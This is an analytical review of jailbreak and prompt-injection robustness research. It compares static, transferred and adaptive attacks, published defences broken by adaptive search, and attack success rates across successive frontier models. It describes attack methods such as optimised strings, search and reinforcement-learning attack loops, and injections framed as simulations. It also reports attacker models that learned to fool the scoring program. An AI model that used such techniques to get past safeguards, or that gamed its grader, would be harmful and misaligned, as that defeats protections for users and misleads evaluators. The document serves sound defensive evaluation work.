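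Tseng and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), tested KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much adversarial training as the network that lost 47% of its games. They trained new attackers that beat both networks, and a human expert could reproduce the attacks.

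## Testing with transferred attacks and with attackers who adapt

KataGo's developers trained their network until the original attack stopped working, but a retrained attacker then beat the network. Language models show much the same pattern when researchers test them with increasingly strong attacks.

### Static, transferred and adaptive tests

Static attacks are the easiest to run. A tester tries a published collection of attacks on the model and counts how many succeed. Because the collection stays the same, results from different models are easy to compare, but developers can also download it and train their models on it.

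Testing with transferred attacks simulates an attacker who practises on an open-weight model, where attempts are free and unmonitored, and then uses the best results on a commercial one. The attacks may be new to the target's developer, but they aren't tailored to the target's weaknesses. An adaptive attacker looks for those weaknesses, so adaptive testing is the most demanding kind. Its results are also the hardest to compare across models because they depend on the attacker's skill and budget.

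Let $F$ be a fixed collection of attacks, and let $A$ be all the attacks an adaptive attacker can find within its budget. Suppose that a scenario counts as broken when at least one attack works, and that the adaptive attacker starts with the published attacks. Then $A$ includes everything in $F$, and

$$B(F)\le B(A),$$

where $B$ is the share of scenarios broken. A low static result is therefore only a lower limit on what an adaptive attacker could achieve, while a high one is already enough to show that the defence fails. Nasr and colleagues accept the consequence that testing can never prove a defence robust. The most a tester can do is try as hard as possible to break it, and fail.

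### Transfer from open models to closed ones

The best-known transfer result comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG, the string-optimising attack that Howe and colleagues later used on classifiers. GCG needs access to a model's internals, which commercial developers keep private. Zou and colleagues therefore optimised strings on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, using 25 harmful requests, and tested the strings on closed models with 388 other requests.

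| Target in 2023 | Request alone | Best short string | At least one of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

All five targets are long obsolete, but two details of the experiment still matter. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which Zou and colleagues suggest may explain the high success rates against OpenAI's models. They also found that transfer improved during the first half of the optimisation and then got worse, even as the attack strings kept improving slightly against the models used to optimise them. An attack can fit those models too closely, so the strongest attack on one model isn't always the best for another.

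### Transfer between newer models

Newer evidence comes from a public prompt injection contest that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

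The organisers then selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran each one against every model. Attacks transferred much better between some models than others, and the direction mattered. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

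A tester who chooses the wrong source of attacks can therefore get a misleading result. Testing Opus 4.5 only with the attacks that had beaten Qwen would have given an attack success rate of zero, but participants who attacked Opus 4.5 directly broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit a more basic weakness in how most models follow instructions. Another explanation is that better attackers wrote those attacks. A small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and anyone who could break Opus 4.5 probably wrote attacks that would work well on almost any model. The transfer results fit both explanations. With only 44 attacks, each percentage for Opus 4.5 has a margin of error of up to about 15 points.

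A model's average transfer rate can also overstate how often attacks transfer to it, because the organisers included attacks that had originally beaten that same model. Opus 4.5 fell to 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks, or about 67. At least half of the 44 attacks that had originally beaten it worked again, so roughly a third or more of those 67 successes weren't transfers.

Some attacks work on other scenarios and models with very little adjustment. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical injections that all presented the task as a simulation. Together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a similar case from an earlier contest, where one injection caused policy violations in 58% of the tested behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

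### Why attacks transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied why some jailbreaks that work on one model also work on another. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, sampling ten replies to each. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the first model and if the two models had similar internal representations of text.

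To measure similarity, they gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activations. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations, making one list per model. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the complete sets of neighbour pairs for the two models, their similarity is

$$m=\frac{|G_1\cap G_2|}{|G_1\cup G_2|}.$$

For example, if the two lists for every prompt share 50 of their 100 neighbours, they contain 150 different prompts in total, so $m$ is 50/150, or about 0.33. Using harmless prompts keeps refusals from affecting the measurement.

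Attack transfer was never weak between highly similar models, but it was also strong between some dissimilar ones. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more similar. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. The similarity between Qwen-2.5 14B and its teacher, Gemma-2 27B, rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning they shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. Jailbreaks developed on the student then worked better on the teacher. The same happened with the other two pairs, although no student had trained on its teacher's answers to harmful requests.

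The experiment shows that a student model can pick up some of another model's weaknesses just by imitating its ordinary behaviour. It is less clear that internal similarity is the cause, because imitation changes the student's answers as well as its activations.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) separate those two things with a simple mathematical example in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. A model computes $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $H$ numbers that represent the input $x$ inside the model, and $w$ contains the weights that turn them into an output. A second model stores the same information as $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, where $Q$ is a rotation, and uses the weights $Q^{T}w$. These weights cancel the rotation, so the two models give identical outputs for every input.

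Any attack that changes the input $x$ therefore affects both models equally. An attack that adds $\delta$ directly to the internal numbers changes the first model's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. If the rotation is random, the best internal attack on the first model is as likely to push the second one in the wrong direction as in the right one. On average, the size of its effect shrinks to a fraction of about

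$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

With 4,096 internal numbers, that is 1.2% of the original effect.

The experiments are consistent with this. Optimised embeddings jailbroke the language models they were made for but had little effect on others. Text strings optimised on two models that also take images as input did transfer to the other models, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Transfer tended to be stronger between models built on the same language model.

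The two explanations are compatible. The similarity score depends only on which prompts are neighbours, and a rotation doesn't change that. Two models could have a perfect similarity score of 1 and still be unaffected by each other's internal attacks. They would share the way they respond to text, and text is all that most attackers can control.

### Whether common competence brings common weaknesses

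Robustness from reasoning depends on general ability, and capable models acquire much of that ability from similar text. If these models also misjudge the same situations, an attack that gets past one model's reasoning could get past the others' too. Robustness from targeted training depends more on each developer's choice of training data, so its gaps should vary more between developers.

The transfer results partly support this worry. Similar models fail on similar jailbreaks, and attacks that beat the most robust model in the contest worked on all the others. But ability itself predicted attack success only weakly. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31, which isn't statistically significant, between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. With 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.74 and 0.29, so greater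 ability might substantially reduce attack success or slightly increase it.

Individual comparisons suggest that training matters more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were also more robust. But these models come from one developer and may have had similar safety training, so greater ability could have added to the robustness from that training. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also found no strong correlation between a model's science score and how often transferred attacks succeeded against it.

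None of this tests extended reasoning very well, because the contest organisers switched thinking off for ten of the 13 models. In the one comparison they made afterwards, the selected attacks worked 30% of the time on Kimi K2 with thinking and 35% without it. The gap might have been larger if the collection hadn't included attacks chosen because they had beaten the thinking version. But the attacks were fixed, and an attacker targeting the thinking version could have revised them.

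### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They used a loop in which an attacker proposes attacks, scores them and uses the most promising to propose the next batch. They ran this loop in four ways.

The gradient method, GCG, is unreliable on text, and the experimenters used it against only one defence. In reinforcement learning, an attacker model makes up to five attempts per session and gets the reply and a score after each one. Training on many sessions improves the attacker. The search method keeps a pool of attacks and uses another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rewrite the best ones, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth method was a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

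| Defence | What it does | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
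| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
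| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The figures for the filters and the first two defences are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rows use different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The experimenters checked the successful attacks by hand, because their attackers sometimes learned to fool the scoring program instead of the defence.

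People did better than the automated search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours people because many of them worked on each scenario, while the search had only one run. Still, the best individual who attempted all 29 broke 75% of them, slightly more than the search. An evaluation that uses only automated attacks could miss weaknesses that a skilled person would find.

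### Training on fixed attacks and on regenerated ones

The effect of targeted training is clearest for MetaSecAlign, because Nasr and colleagues also tested its base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its developers had reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time. In the new tests, a standard static attack succeeded 5% of the time. The table shows results without any additional defence.

| Model | Static attack | Search | Median queries to first success |
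|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The training reduced the static attack's success by 86% but the search's by only 4%, in the relative terms that Xu and colleagues use. It also slowed the search, raising the median number of queries from 14 to 37. That could matter if a service blocks users or sources after repeated suspicious attempts, but it is a small obstacle for an attacker who can practise on an identical copy.

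The three training-based defences used attacks produced by a mix of simple rules and optimisation. Nasr and colleagues compare this to early work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of manipulated images failed once attackers adapted. The classifiers became meaningfully robust only when new attacks were found against the current model throughout training, and only to the kinds of attack included in that search.

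The inner maximum of the adversarial training objective is the strongest allowed attack on the current model. A fixed collection replaces it with a list of attacks that used to be strong. Regenerating the attacks keeps the search up to date but doesn't extend it to new kinds of attack. Howe and colleagues' classifiers, for example, remained vulnerable to attacks that put the malicious string at the start of the input.

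The failure of these three defences is therefore strong evidence against training on fixed attacks, but weaker evidence against adversarial training in general. Nasr and colleagues didn't retrain any of the three while regenerating the attacks, so the claim that this would have worked better rests mainly on experience with images.

An earlier experiment found the same weakness in smaller models. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on agents built from Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. One defence fine-tuned the agent on injections it had already resisted. This lowered the success rate of ordinary injections against the Vicuna agent from 56% to 12%, but strings optimised against the fine-tuned agent raised the rate back above 50%.

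Zhan and colleagues compare optimised attacks on the defended agent with ordinary attacks on the undefended one. Optimised attacks on the undefended agent might have succeeded almost every time, in which case the fine-tuning would still have helped somewhat. The comparison of Llama and MetaSecAlign avoids this problem by using the same search on both models.

### What the twelve defences leave open about reasoning

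None of the twelve defences relied on longer reasoning, so their failure doesn't show that reasoning would have done better against the same attackers. Only a test of reasoning under equally strong attack could show that.

Some of the underlying models do reason, so their results give a few hints about whether reasoning helps. GPT-5 Mini held out best against the search, but the attack success rate against it still rose from 0% with the static attack to 75% with the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget would raise that figure. OpenAI's safety training could also explain some or all of GPT-5 Mini's advantage, so its score doesn't show how much reasoning contributes.

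The human contest included Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens. With no added defence, the share of successful submissions changed as follows:

| Scenario | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging, first task | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| Messaging, second task | 28.8% | 10.7% |
| Office work, first task | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Office work, second task | 4.4% | 5.3% |
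| Travel | 2.9% | 12.8% |

Thinking reduced the success rate in both messaging tasks and increased it in the other three. Each row covers one scenario, and participants could put more effort into some versions than others, so the individual differences are uncertain. The mixed results resemble those for newer models under automated attack, not the steady improvement that Zaremba and colleagues found when o1 had a clear rule to follow.

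### The gap between static and adaptive results

When adaptive attacks succeed far more often than static ones, the defence may recognise familiar attacks without removing the weakness they exploit. Nasr and colleagues tested 32 combinations of four models and eight settings, including one setting with no added defence. In twelve combinations, the static attack never succeeded, but the adaptive search broke between 47% and 89% of scenarios in each.

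Part of such a gap comes from the number of attempts, since the static test used a single template while the search could make 800 queries. Part also comes from the age of the static attacks, because developers have had longer to train against old ones. A developer who finds a large gap should therefore try fresh static attacks and equal numbers of attempts before deciding what caused it.

A small gap between the two tests doesn't necessarily mean the model is robust either. Attack success rates can be low in both because the adaptive attacker is weak, or high in both because the model has no effective defence.

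### Static and adaptive attacks on three Claude models

Much newer models show the same kind of gap at lower success rates. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), Franco (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

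The static attacks disguised requests with encodings, ciphers and standard templates. The adaptive attacks used another AI model to rewrite the request repeatedly, either in a single sequence of attempts or in a tree that kept the most promising branches. Another method, persuasion, had the attacker model rewrite each request once, without seeing any reply, so it was neither a fixed template nor adaptive.

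| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting (incomplete runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

In the static rate, each request counts as six attempts, one per disguise, whereas in the adaptive rate a whole tree search counts as one attempt. The gap remains when both are counted per request. Opus 4.8 had 80 static successes, so static attacks broke at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%, compared with 8.5% for tree search. For Fable 5, the figures are at most 0.2% and 5.0%.

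With the study's settings, tree search could send up to about two dozen prompts per request, four times the number of static disguises. But just over half of its successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, when the attacker writes its opening prompts before seeing any replies. Much of its advantage over static attacks must therefore come from writing a new, plausible disguise for each request, and less of it from learning from refusals than the label "adaptive" suggests.

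The very low static rates are still an improvement, because someone who copies an old template from the internet will almost always fail against Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Franco credits modern safety training, but the study didn't vary training or thinking, so it can't show how much of the protection comes from each.

### When the model doesn't reply

The three models differed greatly in how often they replied at all. An empty reply can't be harmful, so a model that often stays silent gets a better score. For any attack, the overall success rate is a product of two factors:

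$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{reply})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{reply})$$

Tree search got a reply from Fable 5 in about 51.5% of attempts and succeeded in 9.74% of those, which gives an overall success rate of 5.02%.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got a reply, both attacks | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search success, given a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
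| Persuasion success, given a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

When the models replied, tree search succeeded almost as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. Its overall success rate was lower against Fable 5 mostly because Fable 5 replied less often. Under persuasion, success rates still differ widely between the models, and the rate against Fable 5.1 is almost 14 times the rate against Fable 5.

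An empty reply still protects people, so the overall rate is the right one to estimate how much harmful material gets out. The conditional rate is more useful for finding where the protection comes from. But an empty reply might come from an external filter instead of the model, and a tester who sees only the output can't necessarily tell which.

The conditional rate is also biased, because the prompts that got replies weren't a random sample. Fable 5 may have not replied to the most obviously harmful ones. If it had replied to those too, nearly all of those replies might have been refusals, and the attack success rate among replies would have been below 9.74%.

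### A newer model and a newer attacker

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the least robust to the two attacks that all three faced. The attacks' combined success rate was 8.19% against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.72% against Fable 5. Fable 5 had the lowest rate no matter how many judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded, but the order of the other two models depends on that number. Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two judges were enough, and better when at least three had to agree.

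A more serious problem with comparing the two Fable models is that the attacker changed too. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a version of Qwen3-32B modified to remove its refusals, and some months later attacked Fable 5.1 with a similarly modified Qwen3.8-27B. The model that scored replies during the tree search also changed. The newer attacker may have been better.

Franco argues that this can't explain the whole difference, because a stronger attacker should do better with both methods by roughly the same factor. The success rate for persuasion rose about eighteenfold between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, while the study describes the tree-search gap as exactly zero once the model has replied. The study's own figures of 9.74% and 12.07% don't match that description, although the gap is much smaller than for persuasion.

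The argument also depends on a doubtful assumption. Success in one-shot persuasion depends on how well the attacker writes its only prompt, while tree search lets a weaker writer make up for a poor first attempt with later ones. A better attacker could therefore improve persuasion much more than search, which is the pattern in the data.

The child safety results are better evidence that the target itself changed. Tree search succeeded on 10.2% of those requests against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker wouldn't normally do worse. The drop shows some change in the model's behaviour, but we can't tell from it how much of the overall increase came from the model. Franco could test this directly by running the newer attacker against Fable 5, but hasn't yet done so.

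## Comparing successive models

Franco's comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 is hard to interpret because the attacker changed along with the model. Many published trends have the same problem, since developers often replace a test when they release a new model.

### What has to stay fixed

An attack success rate depends on the model, the attacks, the tasks, the number of attempts, the external safeguards, the thinking setting and the software through which the model acts. Two results measure a difference between models only if everything else is the same. Anthropic has sometimes retested a model under different conditions, and the results show how much the conditions matter.

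| Model | What changed between tests | Earlier attack success | Later attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Better browser safeguards | 10.7% of attempts | 2.0% of attempts |
| Sonnet 5 | 110 browser environments instead of 129 | 0.93% of attempts | 0.28% of attempts |
| Opus 5 | A filter now passes some coding requests to Opus 4.8 | 0.56% of attempts | 2.68% of attempts |
| Opus 5 | More scenarios and attacks, and the same filter | 2.0% within 15 attempts | 4.8% within 15 attempts |

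The Sonnet 4 figures come from Anthropic's account of its browser defences. The other rows compare Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 with the September card for Fable 5.1. In the coding test, Sonnet 5 had almost the same result both times, and none of its requests went to another model. The attacker therefore hadn't improved, and the filter explains why Opus 5 seemed to get worse.

Better safeguards can easily make a newer model look more robust than its predecessor when it isn't. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against both Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5. The rate was 10.7% for Sonnet 4 with the old browser safeguards and 1.9%, or 82% lower, for Sonnet 4.5 with the improved ones.

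Comparing models at different numbers of attempts can exaggerate progress in a similar way. On a Gray Swan benchmark in the July card, a single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 5.5% and 2.0%. The improvement is less than threefold on either measure, but it would look 27-fold if the old model's 15-attempt rate were compared with the new model's single-attempt rate. The thinking setting needs recording too, because attacks on some models succeed about twice as often with thinking on as with it off.

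Even a published figure for a single model can change. The Decoder reported 63% within a hundred attempts for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 gives 16.5% for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, after Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected errors in the benchmark's grading. The correction may not explain the whole gap, because the February figure covers only injections by third parties and the earlier one may have covered more.

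Even when every condition is the same, the result applies only to the attacker that the tester used. The February card compares Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on 14 computer-use scenarios, with thinking off and 200 attempts at each. An older version of the Shade attacker broke four scenarios against Opus 4.5 and one against Opus 4.6. A stronger version broke 12 against each model, though the share of its attempts that succeeded fell from 35.4% against Opus 4.5 to 20.0% against Opus 4.6.

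A developer who makes a test harder should also run the old model on the new version, so that the harder test isn't mistaken for a drop in robustness. Browser attacks succeeded in 0.29% of attempts against Opus 4.6 in February and 31.5% against Opus 4.8 in May, but the May test was harder. Anthropic had replaced the older test because it was too easy, and the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 on that test was also close to zero.

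### How long experts need to break a model

Testers can avoid the problem of outdated attacks by letting experts attack each model however they like and measuring how long they need. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* takes this approach. It was published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 leading models, and covers models released up to October 2025.

Its experts looked for universal jailbreaks that would make a model answer requests related to biological weapons and similar misuse. They needed 10 minutes for one system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. But they found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

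The 40-fold increase compares only two systems. The Institute doesn't name them or say that they came from the same developer, so the increase may partly reflect a difference between companies. The 10-minute result also depended on an attack that was already public, while the later system required a new one. The experts had probably become more skilled in the meantime, which would make the true improvement larger than the measured one.

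The time also reflects more than the model's own resistance. The Institute credits several layers of protection, including classifiers that monitor conversations and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. It also credits safety training such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which combines both sources of robustness by teaching a model to reason about safety rules.

Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the Institute, attributes the gains mainly to effort and investment. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to resist, and says there is no evidence yet that such understanding has been the main cause of improvement.

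His best evidence comes from a single model, which his team jailbroke in about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. General ability alone can't explain this thirtyfold gap, because the same model received both kinds of request. Companies have put far more work into preventing biological misuse, including filters that cover nothing else.

Reasoning may still explain part of the gap. The Institute points out that a category is easier to defend when it has few harmless uses, and a model can apply a rule more reliably when there are fewer borderline cases. Davies's comparison rules out ability as the only cause, but ability could still help more in some categories than in others.

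### What a weak correlation can hide

The Institute also compared models' scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest run with Gray Swan. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust. The correlation was about 0.31 ($R^2=0.097$), so a linear fit on GPQA scores accounts for just under 10% of the variation in robustness. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of the same strength in their later contest.

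This is good evidence that a buyer can't judge a model's robustness from its science score. It is much weaker evidence about whether making a model more capable, and changing nothing else, would make it more robust. Suppose that robustness $y$ depends on capability $c$, safety effort $e$ and other influences $u$:

$$y=\alpha+\beta c+\gamma e+u$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the baseline, $\beta$ is the effect of capability, and $\gamma$ is the effect of safety effort. If $u$ is unrelated to capability, a comparison that leaves out safety effort doesn't estimate $\beta$. It estimates

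$$\beta+\gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c,e)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}.$$

The fraction is positive if developers of more capable models also work harder on safety, and negative if they work less hard. A negative value can cancel out a real benefit from capability, as in this invented example:

| Developer | Capability of three successive models | Scenarios withstood, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A, with a large safety effort | 60, 70, 80 | 50, 60, 70 |
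| B, with a small safety effort | 70, 80, 90 | 20, 30, 40 |

Within each company, every ten points of capability go with ten more scenarios withstood. Across all six models, $R^2$ is below 0.01.

A company usually improves its safety training as its models become more capable, so the trend across its successive models makes capability look more protective than it is. Models of different sizes released together make a better comparison, since they are more likely to have had similar safety training.

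### Four leading models under the same attacks

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) compares companies directly. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, broke known jailbreaks into components, built a tool that recombines them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The score is the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with this tool.

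| Model, July 2026 | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains; $24 for cyber attacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |

The most robust models cost at least 240 times as much to break as Grok. FAR.AI attributes their safeguards to more than a year of investment in layered defences, and says known defences exist for every weakness it found.

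Because the attacks and conditions were the same, the gap can't come from one model facing an easier test. But the leaderboard can't show how much of the gap comes from capability, because it has too few models (four), the best defended may also be the most capable, and it scores whole systems, including filters and monitors. The requirement to succeed on three quarters of requests may magnify the gap, since an attack that works on 70% of them doesn't count.

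FAR.AI assumes a low-effort attacker in its figures. For some of the models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's July result for Fable 5 doesn't conflict with Franco's, because an attack can succeed on 5% of requests and still be far below 75%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt injection result makes it harder to attribute its high score here to general ability. In the July card, Gray Swan's injections succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, ten times the rate for Opus 5. If Sol's reasoning were its main protection against jailbreaks, one would expect it to help more against planted instructions, where the rule is usually clearer. Targeted work on dangerous requests is a simpler explanation for the difference between Sol's jailbreak and injection results.

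### Capability and injection success in INFUSE

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long computing tasks, such as fixing and deploying software. They planted malicious instructions in files, settings and program output. Each model used the same simple software, with one command per turn and no added defences. Across 26,220 runs, an AI judge found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded, averaged over the models.

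The correlation between attack success and MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. The corresponding $R^2$ of about 0.08 is very close to the Institute's figure, although the attacks, models and capability test were different. The published plot omits three of the 19 models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the best at the tasks. With 16 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.68 and 0.25.

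The spread in robustness was much narrower than in FAR.AI's tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut many of its runs short, so that rate isn't evidence of robustness. Excluding that model, the rates run from 8.4% to 41.9%, so an attacker needs about five times as many attempts per success against the most robust model as against the least. FAR.AI's spread was probably wider partly because it also tested commercial safeguards, and companies differ greatly in how much they invest in those.

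In *INFUSE*, models that took more steps on ordinary tasks were more vulnerable on average, with a correlation of about 0.50. But within a single model, longer runs were no more likely to end in a successful attack. The extra steps therefore probably don't cause the vulnerability, and the models that take more of them must differ in some other way.

Comparing sizes within a family gives mixed results. The larger model was more robust in the Llama family (22.0% against 29.9%) and the Gemma family (13.8% against 18.7%). In Qwen2.5, the 32-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than the 14-billion-parameter one (25.7% against 20.9%). Weak models may also fail at the attacker's task, which would hide part of any benefit from capability. GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, completed only 17.5% of the ordinary tasks.

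The software surrounding the model mattered a great deal. The experimenters reran 456 successful combinations of task and attack in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of the drop is due to chance, because an attack that worked once won't always work again. But a developer who changes the software between releases could easily mistake its effect for an improvement in the model.

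### Prompt injection across Claude releases

Anthropic's browser test is the longest comparison of models on the same tasks. The results for the first four models below come from Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, and those for the other three come from its July card. Both cards used the same 129 environments, with ten attempts at each. All results shown here are with thinking on.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no added safeguards | Environments broken, no added safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, May safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, July safeguards |
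|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 76.0% | 23.6% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 78.3% | 4.2% | – |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 14.0% | 2.4% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 55.0% | – | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 7.0% | – | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 8.5% | – | 0% |

The attacks were fixed, and testers had developed them against Opus 4.7, which put that model at a disadvantage. VentureBeat nevertheless took the fall from 50.7% to 31.5% as a sign that each generation was more robust, and incorrectly said that the attacker adapted in real time.

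The May card's other tests suggest that this disadvantage explains much of the apparent progress from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. With thinking on, Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor in all four:

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, share of attempts | 2.34% | 7.03% |
| Computer use, share of attempts | 0.46% | 7.14% |
| Older Gray Swan benchmark, within 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% |
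| One-week contest with live attackers | More robust | Less robust |

Opus 4.8 did better only on the test whose attacks came from Opus 4.7. Its improvement over Sonnet 4.6 is more convincing, since it beat that model on every test. However, Sonnet is a less capable line than Opus, so this doesn't compare successive models in one line.

Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 in the browser, and also in coding and computer use. Sonnet improved even more, from 50.7% to 0.93%. Mythos got worse, from 5.9% for Mythos Preview to 29.7% for Mythos 5. In coding, the same attacker had no success against Mythos Preview but broke 8 of 40 scenarios against Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark.

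Without safeguards, Mythos Preview was the most robust of the four models in the May card, but Opus 4.8 did better once Anthropic added its detectors. The detectors stopped about 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 59% for Mythos Preview. Under July's strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded against any of the three newest models in the table. These results are useful to customers, but they can't show whether one model is itself more resistant than another.

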